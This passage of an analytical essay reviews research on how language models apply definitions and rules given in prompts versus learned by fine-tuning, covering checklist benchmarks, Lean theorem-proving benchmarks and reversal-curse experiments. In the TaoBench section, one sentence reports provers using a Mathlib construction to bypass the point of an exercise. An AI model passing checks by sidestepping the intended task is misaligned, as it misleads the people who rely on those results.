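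Suppose every task had 17 items, and the model passed each one with probability 0.76, independently of the others. Its chance of solving a task would be

0.76¹⁷ ≈ 0.009

or just under 1%. The real figure is about 24 times higher. With independent errors, the model would have to pass nearly 92% of the items to solve 22.6% of the tasks.

The calculation fails because errors cluster. Imagine that the model passes 95% of the items in half of the tasks and 57% in the other half. It still passes 76% overall, but now it solves

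½ × 0.95¹⁷ + ½ × 0.57¹⁷ ≈ 0.21

of the tasks, almost all of them in the easier half. Differences in checklist length work in the same direction, since a short checklist is easier to complete.

A single mistake can also make a response fail several items. In one task, GPT-5.1 had to plan the assembly of a machine part from a 12-step workflow and several conflicting notes. It chose the correct torque over an outdated figure, but it made positioning a spacer a separate step, so every later step was misnumbered. It also accepted a trainee's offer of an impact driver, which the local procedure didn't allow for. The plan was detailed and mostly sensible, but it failed nine of the 19 items.

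Zhong and colleagues seem too generous in describing most of the failures as near misses. GPT-5.1 failed 281 tasks by exactly one item, only about a fifth of the roughly 1,470 tasks it failed. Even with those 281, it would have solved only about 37% of the benchmark. It passed an average of 71.9% of the items per task, but that average includes the solved tasks at 100% each. The average for failed tasks must therefore be about 64%, so a typical failed answer missed about a third of its checklist.

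Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller open model with 4 billion weights, shows a similar mixture. *ContextGuard* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the model missed at most three items in 48.3% of the tasks it failed. The study used a different grader, so the exact figures aren't comparable with those for GPT-5.1.

### Content and local specifications

Zhong and colleagues also sorted the items by what they test. A content item tests whether the answer states the right thing. A *local specification* is a requirement in the document about the answer's form, procedure or checking. For example, if the task is to find anomalies in an event log, naming event 4072 as the anomaly is content. Including the exact flag `Sequence_Gap_Warning`, which the document requires when an event number is skipped, is a local specification.

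They labelled an item only when GPT-5.1 and a separate rule-based program agreed on the label. By this standard, 55.4% of the items tested local specifications, 22.6% tested content, and the rest were ambiguous. Of the 281 items that alone caused a task to fail, 75.3% tested local specifications.

Despite that figure, GPT-5.1 passed local specifications slightly more often than content items (76.7% against 73.4%). Local specifications account for many failures mainly because there are so many of them. They are still over-represented among the one-item misses, perhaps because a model that makes a content error, such as picking the wrong event, will usually get other items wrong too, whereas it can omit a flag and do everything else correctly.

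The label also covers much more than formatting. Checks and edge cases make up the largest group, at 42.9% of the local specifications, and the order of steps makes up another 12.6%. A model that doesn't raise the flag for a skipped number has failed to apply a rule it had just read, but the sorting doesn't distinguish between misunderstanding the rule and overlooking it.

Zhong and colleagues could trace 95.5% of the local specifications to the task or its context, but a reader could infer only 23.3% from the user's question alone. This may explain why models overlook these rules, since a model that searches the document for the answer to the question can easily miss a logging rule in a different chapter.

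### Listing the obligations before answering

To test this explanation, Zhong and colleagues had the model write down the requirements first. Their method uses four calls to the same model:

1. List: the model reads the document and the task and, without answering, lists what a valid answer must do and where each obligation comes from.
2. Draft: it answers with the document, the task and the list in its prompt. If the list conflicts with the document, the document wins.
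3. Check: it marks each obligation as passed, failed or uncertain, and has to point to words in the draft before it can mark a pass.
4. Repair: it fixes the failed and uncertain points and leaves the rest alone.

In the assembly task, the list included following the workflow order and using the next wrench size up with extra torque if the right wrench was missing. GPT-5.1 then passed all 19 items.

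On the full benchmark, GPT-5.1's score rose from 22.6% to 28.1%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 14.1% to 19.4%. Three annotators who didn't know which answer was which reviewed 100 of the tasks that had gone from fail to pass, and confirmed the change in 92. With the method, GPT-5.1 generated almost five times as much text and took three times as long.

The controls show which parts of the method matter:

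| What GPT-5.1 did | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Answered directly | 22.6% |
| List, draft, check and repair | 28.1% |
| List and draft only | 26.1% |
| All four steps, with a generic list | 24.0% |
| All four steps, with a list from another task | 22.0% |
| Draft only, with a list from another task | 19.8% |
| Check and repair, without a list | 24.3% |
| Generic criticism of the draft | 22.7% |
| Draft first, then list, check and repair | 23.7% |
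| Majority vote, with a similar amount of computation | 24.1% |

The shuffled lists are the least informative of these controls, because a list from another task gives the model wrong instructions and would be expected to lower its score. The generic list and the generic criticism are better evidence, because they give the model a chance to improve its answer without misleading it, and they barely helped. Most of the gain comes from writing the correct list, even without the check and repair.

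There are two reasons for caution. In the first step, the model also saw ten sample checklists from other tasks, which could have taught it what the graders tend to ask for. Without those samples the four steps reached 26.7%, so the samples explain some of the gain but not most of it. Also, several of the control scores are exact multiples of a third of a percentage point. A single run on 300 tasks would produce that pattern, although Zhong and colleagues report using all 1,899. If the controls used a smaller sample, each score could easily be off by two or three points.

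Jin and colleagues provide separate evidence that generic criticism doesn't help much. When Qwen3.5-4B criticised and rewrote its own answers, its score rose only from 9.6% to 10.5%. An unrestricted rewrite can fix one item but break another, and under all-or-nothing scoring the answer still fails. In their method, the model first sorts its draft into requirements it has met, facts it has confirmed, points it may have missed and points that may be wrong, then edits only the last two. This raised the score to 13.9%. Without the rule protecting parts already judged correct, the score reached only 11.1%.

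The two studies' findings on timing differ somewhat. Zhong and colleagues found little benefit from a list written after the draft, but Jin and colleagues sort at that stage and still gain about four points. Some of that gain comes from repeating the original instructions to the model before it drafts. The extra text is short in both studies. Zhong and colleagues ask for 10 to 20 obligations on a complex task, few enough for one node to send to another along with a definition.

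### Misunderstood or left out?

The success of these lists suggests that models often understand a rule but don't apply it. Without seeing the graders' checklists, GPT-5.1 wrote lists that fully covered 62.5% of the local specifications and partly covered another 31.9%. It could evidently find most of the requirements, but it didn't reliably follow them when it answered directly.

Zhong and colleagues report that, of the items that still failed after all four steps, 83% were on the model's list but not carried out. That figure includes items that the list covered only in part. For example, the list might say to log skipped numbers but not give the exact flag, so a model could do everything on the list and still fail. The pass rates they report for each level of coverage imply that about 37% of the remaining failures were fully covered and about 46% partly covered. Only the fully covered failures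 are clear cases of a model stating a rule correctly and then not following it.

Even with the list, GPT-5.1 failed 72% of the tasks, and the benefit was uneven:

| Type of context | Answered directly | With all four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| Procedures | 21.1% | 29.2% |
| Experimental data and simulations | 18.2% | 21.2% |
| Rule systems | 23.2% | 25.2% |

GPT-5.1 gained only two points on rule systems, the type closest to a set of new definitions. Both models that Jin and colleagues tested also gained least on rule systems. Gemini 3 Pro is a partial exception, since it gained about four points on rule systems and slightly less on procedures.

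Omission therefore seems to explain a good part of the failures on specialist knowledge and procedures, but less of those on rule systems. A list can remind a model that a rule exists, but the model still has to work out what follows from it, and tasks in a new mathematical formalism may consist mostly of that reasoning. CL-bench alone can't distinguish overlooking a rule from failing to work out its consequences, because it grades only the finished answer. A more direct test would first ask about each rule on its own, as Wu, Qiu and colleagues did when they asked GPT-4 for the next number in base 9, and then set the full task.

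## Proving theorems from definitions given in the prompt

Mathematicians often introduce a new object at the start of a paper and then prove everything about it from its definition. CL-bench includes some tasks of this kind, but another model grades the answers. Formal proofs allow a stricter test because a computer program can check every step.

### Lean and its library

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. Most users import Mathlib, a library that volunteers maintain. *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (Nabi, Vogl and Nabi, 2026) reports that Mathlib contains more than 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions.

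Many of the theorems are lemmas, small facts that make later proofs shorter. Lean also has automated commands, such as `simp`, which uses suitable lemmas to simplify an expression. Mathlib has many lemmas about its own natural numbers, but someone who defines the natural numbers from scratch has none for the new version until they prove some.

Two correct definitions of the same thing can differ greatly in how easy they are to use. Gusakov, Nelson and Watt (2025), in *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries*, describe a definition in Lean as an interface. People usually arrive at one by trial and error, writing a definition, trying to prove the standard theorems from it, and rewriting it if the proofs are awkward. For example, Mathlib's definition of a matroid, a structure that generalises the independence of vectors, includes both its independent sets and its bases. Either would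 determine the other, but including both lets later proofs use whichever is more convenient.

### The same exercise in two sets of definitions

Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I* builds numbers, sets and limits from first principles, and so does his Lean version of the book, though it makes some use of Mathlib. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes 150 exercises from the Lean version and states each one twice, once with Tao's own definitions, which the prompt includes, and once with only Mathlib's definitions.

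The comparison depends on the two versions being equivalent. GPT-5.1, with access to web search, wrote each Mathlib version. The Lean compiler checked that it was well formed, and GPT-5.1 then judged whether it meant the same as the original. GPT-5.1 rejected 154 drafts, about twice as many as the compiler did, so most of the bad translations were valid Lean with the wrong meaning.

Three people who had taken an equivalent analysis course and knew Lean then reviewed the pairs. They rated 108 as fully equivalent and 31 as nearly equivalent, and corrected the other 11. They agreed closely on the 30 pairs that all three reviewed. GPT-5 Pro then reviewed the pairs again, and one reviewer checked its suggestions. Elsewhere, the paper reports 33 faulty translations, which may include some from this later review. The matching is careful, but about a fifth of the pairs still differ slightly.

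Taylor and colleagues tested specialised provers (models fine-tuned on Lean proofs) and three general models. Each model wrote whole proofs, and an exercise counted as solved if Lean accepted at least one of the model's k attempts (*pass@k*), with k set to 128 for the provers and 8 for the general models.

| Model | Attempts | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
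| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, without written reasoning | 128 | 38.0% | 54.7% | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 41.3% | 69.3% | 28.0 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 22.0% | 50.0% | 28.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 37.3% | 70.7% | 33.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 49.3% | 72.7% | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 52.0% | 64.7% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 46.0% | 60.7% | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 47.3% | 70.0% | 22.7 |

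On average, the provers solved about 26 percentage points fewer of the exercises in Tao's versions than in Mathlib's terms, a drop of roughly two fifths. The general models' average drop was about 17 points. GPT-5.1 solved more of Tao's versions than any of the provers did, although it had only a sixteenth as many attempts.

The gap depends heavily on how many local definitions the exercise needs. On the 35 exercises that need none, the models solved 67.1% of Tao's versions and 68.1% of the Mathlib versions, which suggests that the two sets are otherwise equally hard. On the 34 exercises with ten or more local definitions, they solved only 6.4% of Tao's versions but 53.4% of the Mathlib ones. (That 6.4% corresponds to 13 successes in 204 pairings of a model with an exercise, so the averages probably include GPT-5.1 as well as the five rows of provers.)

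Taylor and colleagues also ran a no-context control that removed Tao's definitions from the prompt. Without them, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 46 exercises instead of 74, and Kimina-Prover solved 30 instead of 33. Many of the remaining successes are weak evidence about how well the models use definitions, because the exercise had no local definitions or had a few that resembled Mathlib's. In some proofs, the model used a Mathlib construction to bypass the point of the exercise.

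Taylor and colleagues conclude from this that the provers don't reliably benefit from definitions in the prompt, and that such definitions can even be harmful. The first claim is fair for Kimina-Prover, but the control doesn't support the second, since every prover did better with the definitions than without them.

### Backwards induction and the squeeze theorem

In one exercise, the models had to prove backwards induction. Suppose that whenever a property P holds for m + 1, it also holds for m. If P holds for some number n, then it holds for every m ≤ n.

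Tao's version builds the natural numbers from zero and an operation written ++, which gives the next number. The prompt defines addition and order as follows:

- 0 + m = m
- (n++) + m = (n + m)++
- n ≤ m means that m = n + a for some a

The natural proof starts from the definition of order. If m ≤ n, then n = m + a for some a, so it is enough to show that P(m + a) implies P(m), by induction on a:

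1. If a = 0, then P(m + 0) has to give P(m). This requires m + 0 = m.
2. If a = b++, then P(m + b++) has to give P(m). This requires m + (b++) = (m + b)++. The assumption about P then gives P(m + b), and the previous case of the induction gives P(m).

Both of the required equations look trivial, but neither is in the prompt, and each needs its own short proof by induction. Addition is defined by recursion on the left-hand number, so Lean accepts 0 + m = m immediately but requires a proof of m + 0 = m. Gusakov and colleagues call the first kind of equality definitional and the second propositional.

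Tao's book proves both equations before it sets this exercise. Taylor and colleagues left them out of the prompt because they gave the models only what Lean needs to read the statement. A student with the book would therefore have had an easier task than the models. The researchers acknowledge that a proof often needs other material, and leave selecting useful lemmas to future work.

Using Mathlib's definitions, a model can prove this by induction on n. If m ≤ n + 1, then either m = n + 1 or m ≤ n. In the first case there is nothing to prove. In the second, P(n + 1) implies P(n), which implies P(m) by the induction hypothesis. Mathlib already contains the facts about order that this proof needs. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's version in none.

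The squeeze theorem went slightly the other way. It concerns three functions with f(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ h(x) on a set E. If f and h both converge to L at a point x₀, then so does g. In Tao's version, f converges to L if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |f(x) − L| < ε for every x in E within δ of x₀. To prove the theorem, take the smaller of the two values of δ for f and h. Within that distance,

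−ε < f(x) − L ≤ g(x) − L ≤ h(x) − L < ε

so |g(x) − L| < ε as well. Mathlib instead defines limits through filters, a more abstract notion that covers many kinds of limit at once. To use it, the model has to restate the inequalities in the language of filters and find the right lemma about them.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved Tao's version in 2 of 128 attempts and the Mathlib version in none. This is weak evidence that the model does better with Tao's definition, although it counts as a clear win under pass@128. If the model were equally good at both versions and succeeded twice in all, both successes would be on Tao's version about a quarter of the time.

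The local definition could still help here because Tao's definition of convergence uses Mathlib's own real numbers, so every library lemma about inequalities and absolute values applies. The natural numbers in the first exercise are new objects, so the library has no lemmas about them. Whether a definition is built from objects already in the library may therefore matter more than whether the definition itself is new.

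### Having a definition and having its lemmas

TaoBench's gap thus combines at least two difficulties. A model may fail to use the definition correctly, or may use it correctly but fail to rebuild the theory that Mathlib would have supplied. Either could explain the score of 0 out of 128 in backwards induction. The steep fall in scores as definitions accumulate doesn't separate the two, because each further definition gives the model more to understand and more lemmas to replace.

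The results by chapter suggest that missing lemmas are not the whole explanation. The set theory chapter has 64 of the 150 exercises. GPT-5.1 solved 51 of them when they were stated in Mathlib's terms and 41 when they were stated in Tao's. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B dropped from 52 to 25. Both models had the same lemmas missing, so something else must explain why Goedel-Prover dropped further.

GPT-5.1 may be better at reading unfamiliar definitions, as Taylor and colleagues believe, or better at proving the missing lemmas along the way. The provers also had at most 8,192 tokens for reasoning, which limited their room to rebuild a theory. A third version of each exercise, with Tao's definitions and the lemmas already proved in the book, would have separated these explanations much better.

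*miniCTX* (Hu, Zhu and Welleck, 2024) is an earlier, similar test. It contains 762 theorems from Lean projects and textbooks, mostly recent ones to keep the material out of training data. For example, a file in one project defines rectangles and squares in the complex plane and proves facts about them, and the model has to prove the next fact. GPT-4o proved 11.7% of the test theorems from the statement alone and 27.1% when it also saw the preceding part of the file (pass@8).

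Hu and colleagues added the parts of this context step by step for one file about entropy. The second model in the table is small, with 1.3 billion weights, and was fine-tuned to write proofs given the surrounding file.

| Contents of the prompt | GPT-4o | Small fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| No context from the file | 8.2% | 14.1% |
| The file's general setup | 2.4% | 25.9% |
| Setup and definitions | 9.4% | 24.7% |
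| Setup, definitions and statements of lemmas | 22.4% | 27.1% |
| The same, with the proofs of the lemmas | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| The same, with comments in English | 31.8% | 35.3% |

Given the definitions, GPT-4o scored barely higher than with no context. Adding the statements of lemmas more than doubled its score, and adding their proofs raised it by almost as much again. The proofs probably helped as worked examples do in other formal systems.

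Judging by these percentages, the experiment used 85 theorems, so a single theorem changes a score by more than a percentage point and the small differences mean little. The experiment also covers only one file and two models that are now old. A strong model might prove the missing lemmas itself. But the large jumps for GPT-4o support the view that much of TaoBench's gap comes from missing theory.

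Hu and colleagues found a similar dependence on automation. Performance on a set of textbook exercises fell substantially when they disabled commands such as `simp`. On theorems that needed only new definitions, a prover that never saw the surrounding file did about as well as one that saw it, because the prover without the file used `simp`. A model can evidently prove some theorems about a new object by letting an automated command handle the definition, so a correct proof isn't always evidence that the model worked with the definition.

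Extra lemmas help much less when the problem uses familiar objects. Nabi and colleagues gave five models related theorems or Mathlib lemmas along with competition problems in standard terms, and no kind of addition raised any model's score by more than 3 points. Their system chose the lemmas automatically, though, and better-chosen ones might have helped more. Fine-tuning on Lean proofs added 33 to 38 points for the models they could compare before and after. A prover that depends this much on training on Mathlib has little else to use when Mathlib's lemmas no longer apply.

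The best prompt for a new object probably contains the definition, the basic lemmas and a few proofs. The lemmas and proofs make the prompt longer, which is a drawback when a tree of model calls has to pass it on many times.

### Agents that can call the compiler

The provers in TaoBench had to write a proof without compiling it. Someone working in Lean would compile a draft, read the error messages and try again. By late 2026, models that worked this way could often build a missing theory themselves.

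*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal et al., 2026) contains 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources, on subjects from elliptic curves to probability, chosen to go beyond what Mathlib covers directly. Experts wrote the formal statements and the definitions they need. A typical statement depends on five definitions or other declarations from outside Mathlib, which total about 22 lines of Lean. The agent may not change these, but it can add its own definitions and lemmas, search Mathlib and compile its work, spending up to $200 per task. A separate program then checks that the agent has proved exactly the original statement.

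OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 281 of the 341 tasks. Claude Opus 5 came second with 211, and all nine models compared solved at least 150. In GPT-6 Astra's successful proofs, 94% of the code was supporting definitions and lemmas, and the other 6% proved the statements the experts had written. The typical solution had about 300 lines and used 20 new lemmas. Most of the work was therefore building a theory around the given definitions.

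Arnal and colleagues also gave two models one attempt, without tools, at each of the 230 tasks with only one statement to prove. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 2.6% of them, compared with 70.9% as an agent, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 1.3%, compared with 64.3%. On a smaller set of 72 tasks, removing the agents' dedicated Mathlib search tool made little difference. Without either way of running Lean, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 4 tasks instead of 43 or 44.

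These results change how to interpret TaoBench's low scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.6% score can hardly mean that it failed to understand the definitions in all the other tasks, since it solved most of them with the same definitions once it could compile its drafts. A proof of several hundred lines is very likely to contain some error that Lean rejects, and the model can't find it without the compiler. TaoBench's proofs are shorter and its provers had 128 attempts, so such errors probably lower its scores less, but their effect would also increase with the amount of theory a proof has to rebuild.

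However, AutoformBench doesn't test new mathematics. Its definitions are new to Mathlib, but the subjects appear in many textbooks that the models have probably seen in training. When Arnal and colleagues removed the textbook passages, which contain the informal proofs, Claude Opus 5 solved 200 tasks instead of 204. They attribute the small difference to how much mathematics the models already know. The benchmark also has no matching version where Mathlib supplies the missing theory, so it doesn't measure how much the unfamiliar definitions lower the models' scores.

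Another way to supply lemmas is to have a model plan them. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The system first writes a "blueprint" of definitions and lemmas that lead up to the theorem, then tries to prove each lemma in a separate call. Each call is given only its lemma and the definitions and earlier lemmas that the blueprint lists for it, and it can use the compiler and search Mathlib. If some lemmas remain unproved, the system revises the blueprint.

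On PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an undergraduate competition, this system solved 29.8% with the first blueprint and 75.6% after up to 16 revisions. Typical revisions split a hard lemma into easier ones, correct a false lemma, or give a lemma access to results it needs. The problems use standard mathematics, so the score reflects planning and supplying missing lemmas more than handling unfamiliar concepts.

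Models seem weaker at writing good definitions than at proving theorems from them. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, cite an expert review of Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which found that the model repaired individual proofs well but wrote poor definitions and interfaces. They also cite ArXivLean, a test of 41 theorems from recent research, of which no model had proved more than 20%. Those theorems are less likely than textbook ones to be in training data, but they may also be harder.

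### New constructions in the proofs of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI models proved major conjectures with constructions that nobody had used before. The best example is the Unique Games Conjecture, which is roughly that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). OpenAI released a proof in October, along with a version checked in Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, called the proof's central construction a "completely new bizarre code" (quoted in Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

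*What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes the properties of this construction. Let V be a set of strings of bits, which one adds bit by bit without carrying, and let K be a smaller set of such strings inside V. The construction has two parts:

- a map C that sends every string in V to one in K, such that C(x + k) = C(x) + k for every k in K
- a random string a, the "noise", which rarely changes the result when added to the input, so C(x + a) usually equals C(x)

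As a small example of the first property, let V be the set of three-bit strings and let K consist of 000 and 001. Let C send pqr to 00 followed by the bit r + pq, again without carrying. Flipping the last bit of the input then always flips the last bit of the output. The product pq makes the map nonlinear, as the construction requires.

The difficult part is choosing C and the noise together. The noise must leave C almost unaffected, but any sufficiently rich collection of linear checks on the string must detect the noise at least one time in eight. An existing theorem then applies unchanged. In 2018, Barak, Kothari and Steurer tried to reach the same goal with more complicated tests, but could not combine them. The new proof instead keeps the simple test and changes the noise.

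The proof is strong evidence that models can reason at length about something absent from their training. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an unreleased internal model produced it. Unless OpenAI trained the model further during the work, its weights stayed fixed, so the new code existed only in text that the model had written and could read back. A model that was generally unable to work with concepts that exist only in the prompt could not have produced the proof.

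A model's use of a construction it invented is much weaker evidence about how well it uses definitions from somebody else. A model that invents a construction can choose one that suits the theorems it already has, as happened here, while someone given a definition may find that no known lemma applies to it. The inventor can also draw on its earlier reasoning, including the failed alternatives and the purpose of each condition, while a reader may get only the final definition.

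The proofs are also a selection of successes. They show that proving a famous conjecture this way is possible, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody has published how often the same model introduced a new concept and made no progress with it. There is also no version of the problem in familiar terms to compare with, so the proofs can't be used to measure a gap like TaoBench's.

In some cases a model may have worked from a written account of a new argument. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's description of an earlier set of results, in which a version of Astra found the arguments, people prepared them as manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each. If the model wrote the Lean proofs from the manuscripts, it was using definitions from its prompt. But the manuscripts would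 also have contained the lemmas and the whole proofs, and the model had helped to write them.

*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) involved more exchange between model calls. The conjecture concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. Turturean used many instances of an unreleased Anthropic model. Some proposed ideas, others combined and tested them, and others supervised the work and communication. Lean has checked the result. Some instances presumably had to use concepts that others had introduced, but one successful run can't show how much was lost in the exchange, or how many lemmas and explanations had to accompany each concept.

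Moshkovitz describes a more direct but informal case. She found the Unique Games paper almost impossible to read without AI help, so she asked Astra what the noise construction guarantees, and it put together a reasonable answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. An experimenter could make this a controlled test by giving a fresh model only the definition of the construction and asking it to prove one of the paper's lemmas, then repeating the task with the earlier lemmas included. The difference between the two success rates would measure how much the model depends on the supporting theory when the concept was certainly not in its training data.

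## The same new material in the prompt and in fine-tuning

cousin_it objects that short-lived workers have no time to become fluent in anything new. This objection matters for models only if fine-tuning on new material gives them something that reading it in the prompt does not.

To compare learning from the prompt with learning from fine-tuning, an experimenter has to give both versions of a model the same texts and ask them the same questions. If the training set has thirty paraphrases of a fact and the prompt has only one, a difference in scores may come from the extra paraphrases. The questions should also require inferences that aren't stated in the texts. For example, if the texts say that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, the experimenter could ask how troff and yomp are related, which neither version can answer by repeating a sentence.

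### Two failures after fine-tuning

Interest in this comparison grew out of two experiments in 2023. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on short sentences about invented celebrities. In one group of 30 facts the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another group of 30 the description always came first. The model saw each fact in 30 paraphrases, then answered questions in new wordings:

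| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the fine-tuned models assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name in any of 12 training runs. The training set also included 30 other facts in both orders, to show the model that such facts can be reversed, but this did not help.

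When Berglund and colleagues put a fact in the prompt and asked for it in reverse, nearly all sizes of GPT-3 scored 100%. This was not a fair comparison with fine-tuning, however. The prompt contained three solved examples of the task and only the relevant fact, placed directly before the question, while the fine-tuned model had to find the fact among everything it had learned.

The result matters for definitions because people use them in both directions. Someone who learns that a plest is a triangle with two equal angles should be able to describe a plest and to call such a triangle a plest. A model fine-tuned only on sentences that begin "A plest is" might be able to describe a plest but fail to give the name when shown the description.

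The other experiment tested whether a model can act on a description. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. One, Pangolin, answers every question in German. They then asked the model an ordinary question in English and had it reply as Pangolin. The prompt didn't mention German, and the model wasn't allowed to reason in writing first.

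GPT-3 scored 2% across the seven chatbots before fine-tuning, and at most 6% after training on 300 identical copies of each description. It scored 17% when trained on 300 paraphrases instead. The best model scored 9% on a harder version, in which the prompt gave only the name of the company that makes the chatbot, so the model had to combine two facts from different training texts.

Even the smallest models learned to state what each chatbot does, so the difficulty was in behaving as the chatbot would. GPT-3 could already answer in German, and a rule that was new to it would presumably have been harder to follow.

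### Nonsense categories in Gemini 1.5 Flash

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) later ran a more careful comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of texts or put the same texts in its prompt. They scored the model by which of several candidate answers it gave the highest probability, so it could not reason in writing in either condition.

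They used four datasets:

- The celebrity sentences from *The Reversal Curse*, with four names to choose from.
- A hundred comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp.
- 69 pairs of statements like the one about glon, troff and yomp, with six possible conclusions.
- About 2,200 short encyclopedia-style articles on 110 categories of animals and objects.

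The articles followed the structure of real categories, but nonsense words replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives. Dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and warm-blooded became "rony". Given that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, the model should infer that gruds are rony. The wrong options were properties of other categories in the same articles, so the model could not identify the right answer by familiarity alone.

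| Test | How the prompt compared with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | Nearly perfect, against nearly zero |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | Better, by a smaller margin |
| Pairs of statements | Much better, though fine-tuning beat chance |
| Articles: trained facts in new words | Somewhat better |
| Articles: reversals and two-step inferences | Clearly better |
| Articles: held-out categories | Hardly any better |

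The fine-tuned model scored nearly zero on the celebrities, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It always chose a name that had come at the end of some training sentence, whatever the description said. The people being asked about had appeared only at the start of sentences, so the model never chose them. The prompt's advantage is real, but it would look smaller if the fine-tuned model had guessed at random.

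Fine-tuned models scored above chance on reversals within the articles. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the models could infer the reversed statements from other facts. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may work out that eagles are birds if it has also learned that eagles have wings.

The test with held-out categories is the closest of these to an in-context definition. The texts gave only each category's parent category, and the model had to infer everything else, much as if it had been told only that a grud is a kind of abme. The prompt barely helped on this test, which is the study's most discouraging result for anyone who relies on definitions in prompts.

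But the set-up may have been biased against prompting. Because the model performed worse as prompts grew longer, Lampinen and colleagues gave it only a random eighth of the documents for their largest datasets. They considered this acceptable because many facts appeared more than once. If they sampled the articles this way, as seems likely, the one fact about a held-out category may often have been missing from the prompt.

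The prompt's advantage also depended on the model. On some tests, including the two-step inferences, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the texts in its prompt than after plain fine-tuning. Small models had similar trouble with hidden-rule puzzles, where stating the rules hardly helped Qwen3.8-27B.

### Nonsense names in a long prompt

With the new material in the prompt, the model scored nearly perfectly on celebrity reversals but had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on nonsense comparisons, although both tests only required reversing a sentence. To find out why, Lampinen and colleagues repeated the celebrity test with nonsense words in place of the names. The model then did much worse when given the material in the prompt.

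Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model searches a long text less effectively when it has no prior associations with the words in it. A model associates a name like Daphne Barrington with a person who has a profession, which may help it match the name with a film. It has no such associations with "femp". Another possible cause is that short made-up words resemble each other, which makes a network keeping track of many of them more likely to mix them up. The experiment, which they describe as preliminary, doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

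This may be mostly a weakness of older or smaller models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well on planning problems when random strings replaced the names, but it could reason at length, while Gemini 1.5 Flash had no opportunity to reason. Still, a long glossary of invented words is probably harder to use than a single definition, and the WinoDict results don't cover long glossaries.

### Adding inferences to the training texts

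A model can often draw an inference from its prompt that it fails to draw after fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues used this to improve the fine-tuning itself:

1. They gave a model one sentence at a time and asked for rephrasings and reversals. From "trillips are taller than zax", for example, it should produce "zax are shorter than trillips".
2. They gave it the whole dataset together with one document, and asked for everything that follows from that document in combination with the others.
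3. They added the results to the original texts and fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on all of them.

This raised the fine-tuned model's scores throughout, often above those of the model given the texts in its prompt. It also worked for the smaller Flash-8B.

However, the prompt and the fine-tuning data no longer contain the same material. Once the training set includes "zax are shorter than trillips", a question about that reversal tests whether the model remembers a sentence, because a model already drew the inference from a prompt before fine-tuning began. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can store conclusions a model has drawn from a prompt, which is worth doing if people will ask about the material many times. It is not good evidence that fine-tuning teaches a model to draw such conclusions. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), a follow-up using some of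 the same datasets, training on added inferences failed completely when the test moved to a new structure of knowledge, which supports this reading.

With the added inferences, the model learned more when the researchers split the texts so that each sentence was a separate training example. Lampinen and colleagues think the model learns little from a sentence that the preceding text makes easy to predict, as when a paraphrase follows the original. The model then makes only a small error, so its weights barely change.

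*New News* (2025) describes the same effect under the name "contextual shadowing". Its models trained on invented news items from fields including mathematics and coding, and they learned less when a training example showed the news before a rephrasing of it or questions about it. Plain fine-tuning again did substantially worse than putting the news in the prompt, but training on questions and answers the model had written itself narrowed the gap. These results matter because Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models.

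### Learning an invented operation from examples

The datasets so far consist of facts. In a smaller experiment, Lampinen and colleagues tested a procedure, the "derivatoid", which looks like differentiation but follows invented rules. Three of them are:

- A power term c·xᵉ becomes (c + e)·xᵉ⁺².
- sin becomes "meep", and cos becomes "morp".
- A product u·v becomes v·u + du·dv, where du and dv are the derivatoids of u and v.

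Take the product 3x⁴ · sin x. Here u is 3x⁴, so du is (3 + 4)x⁴⁺² = 7x⁶. Since v is sin x, dv is meep(x). The derivatoid is therefore

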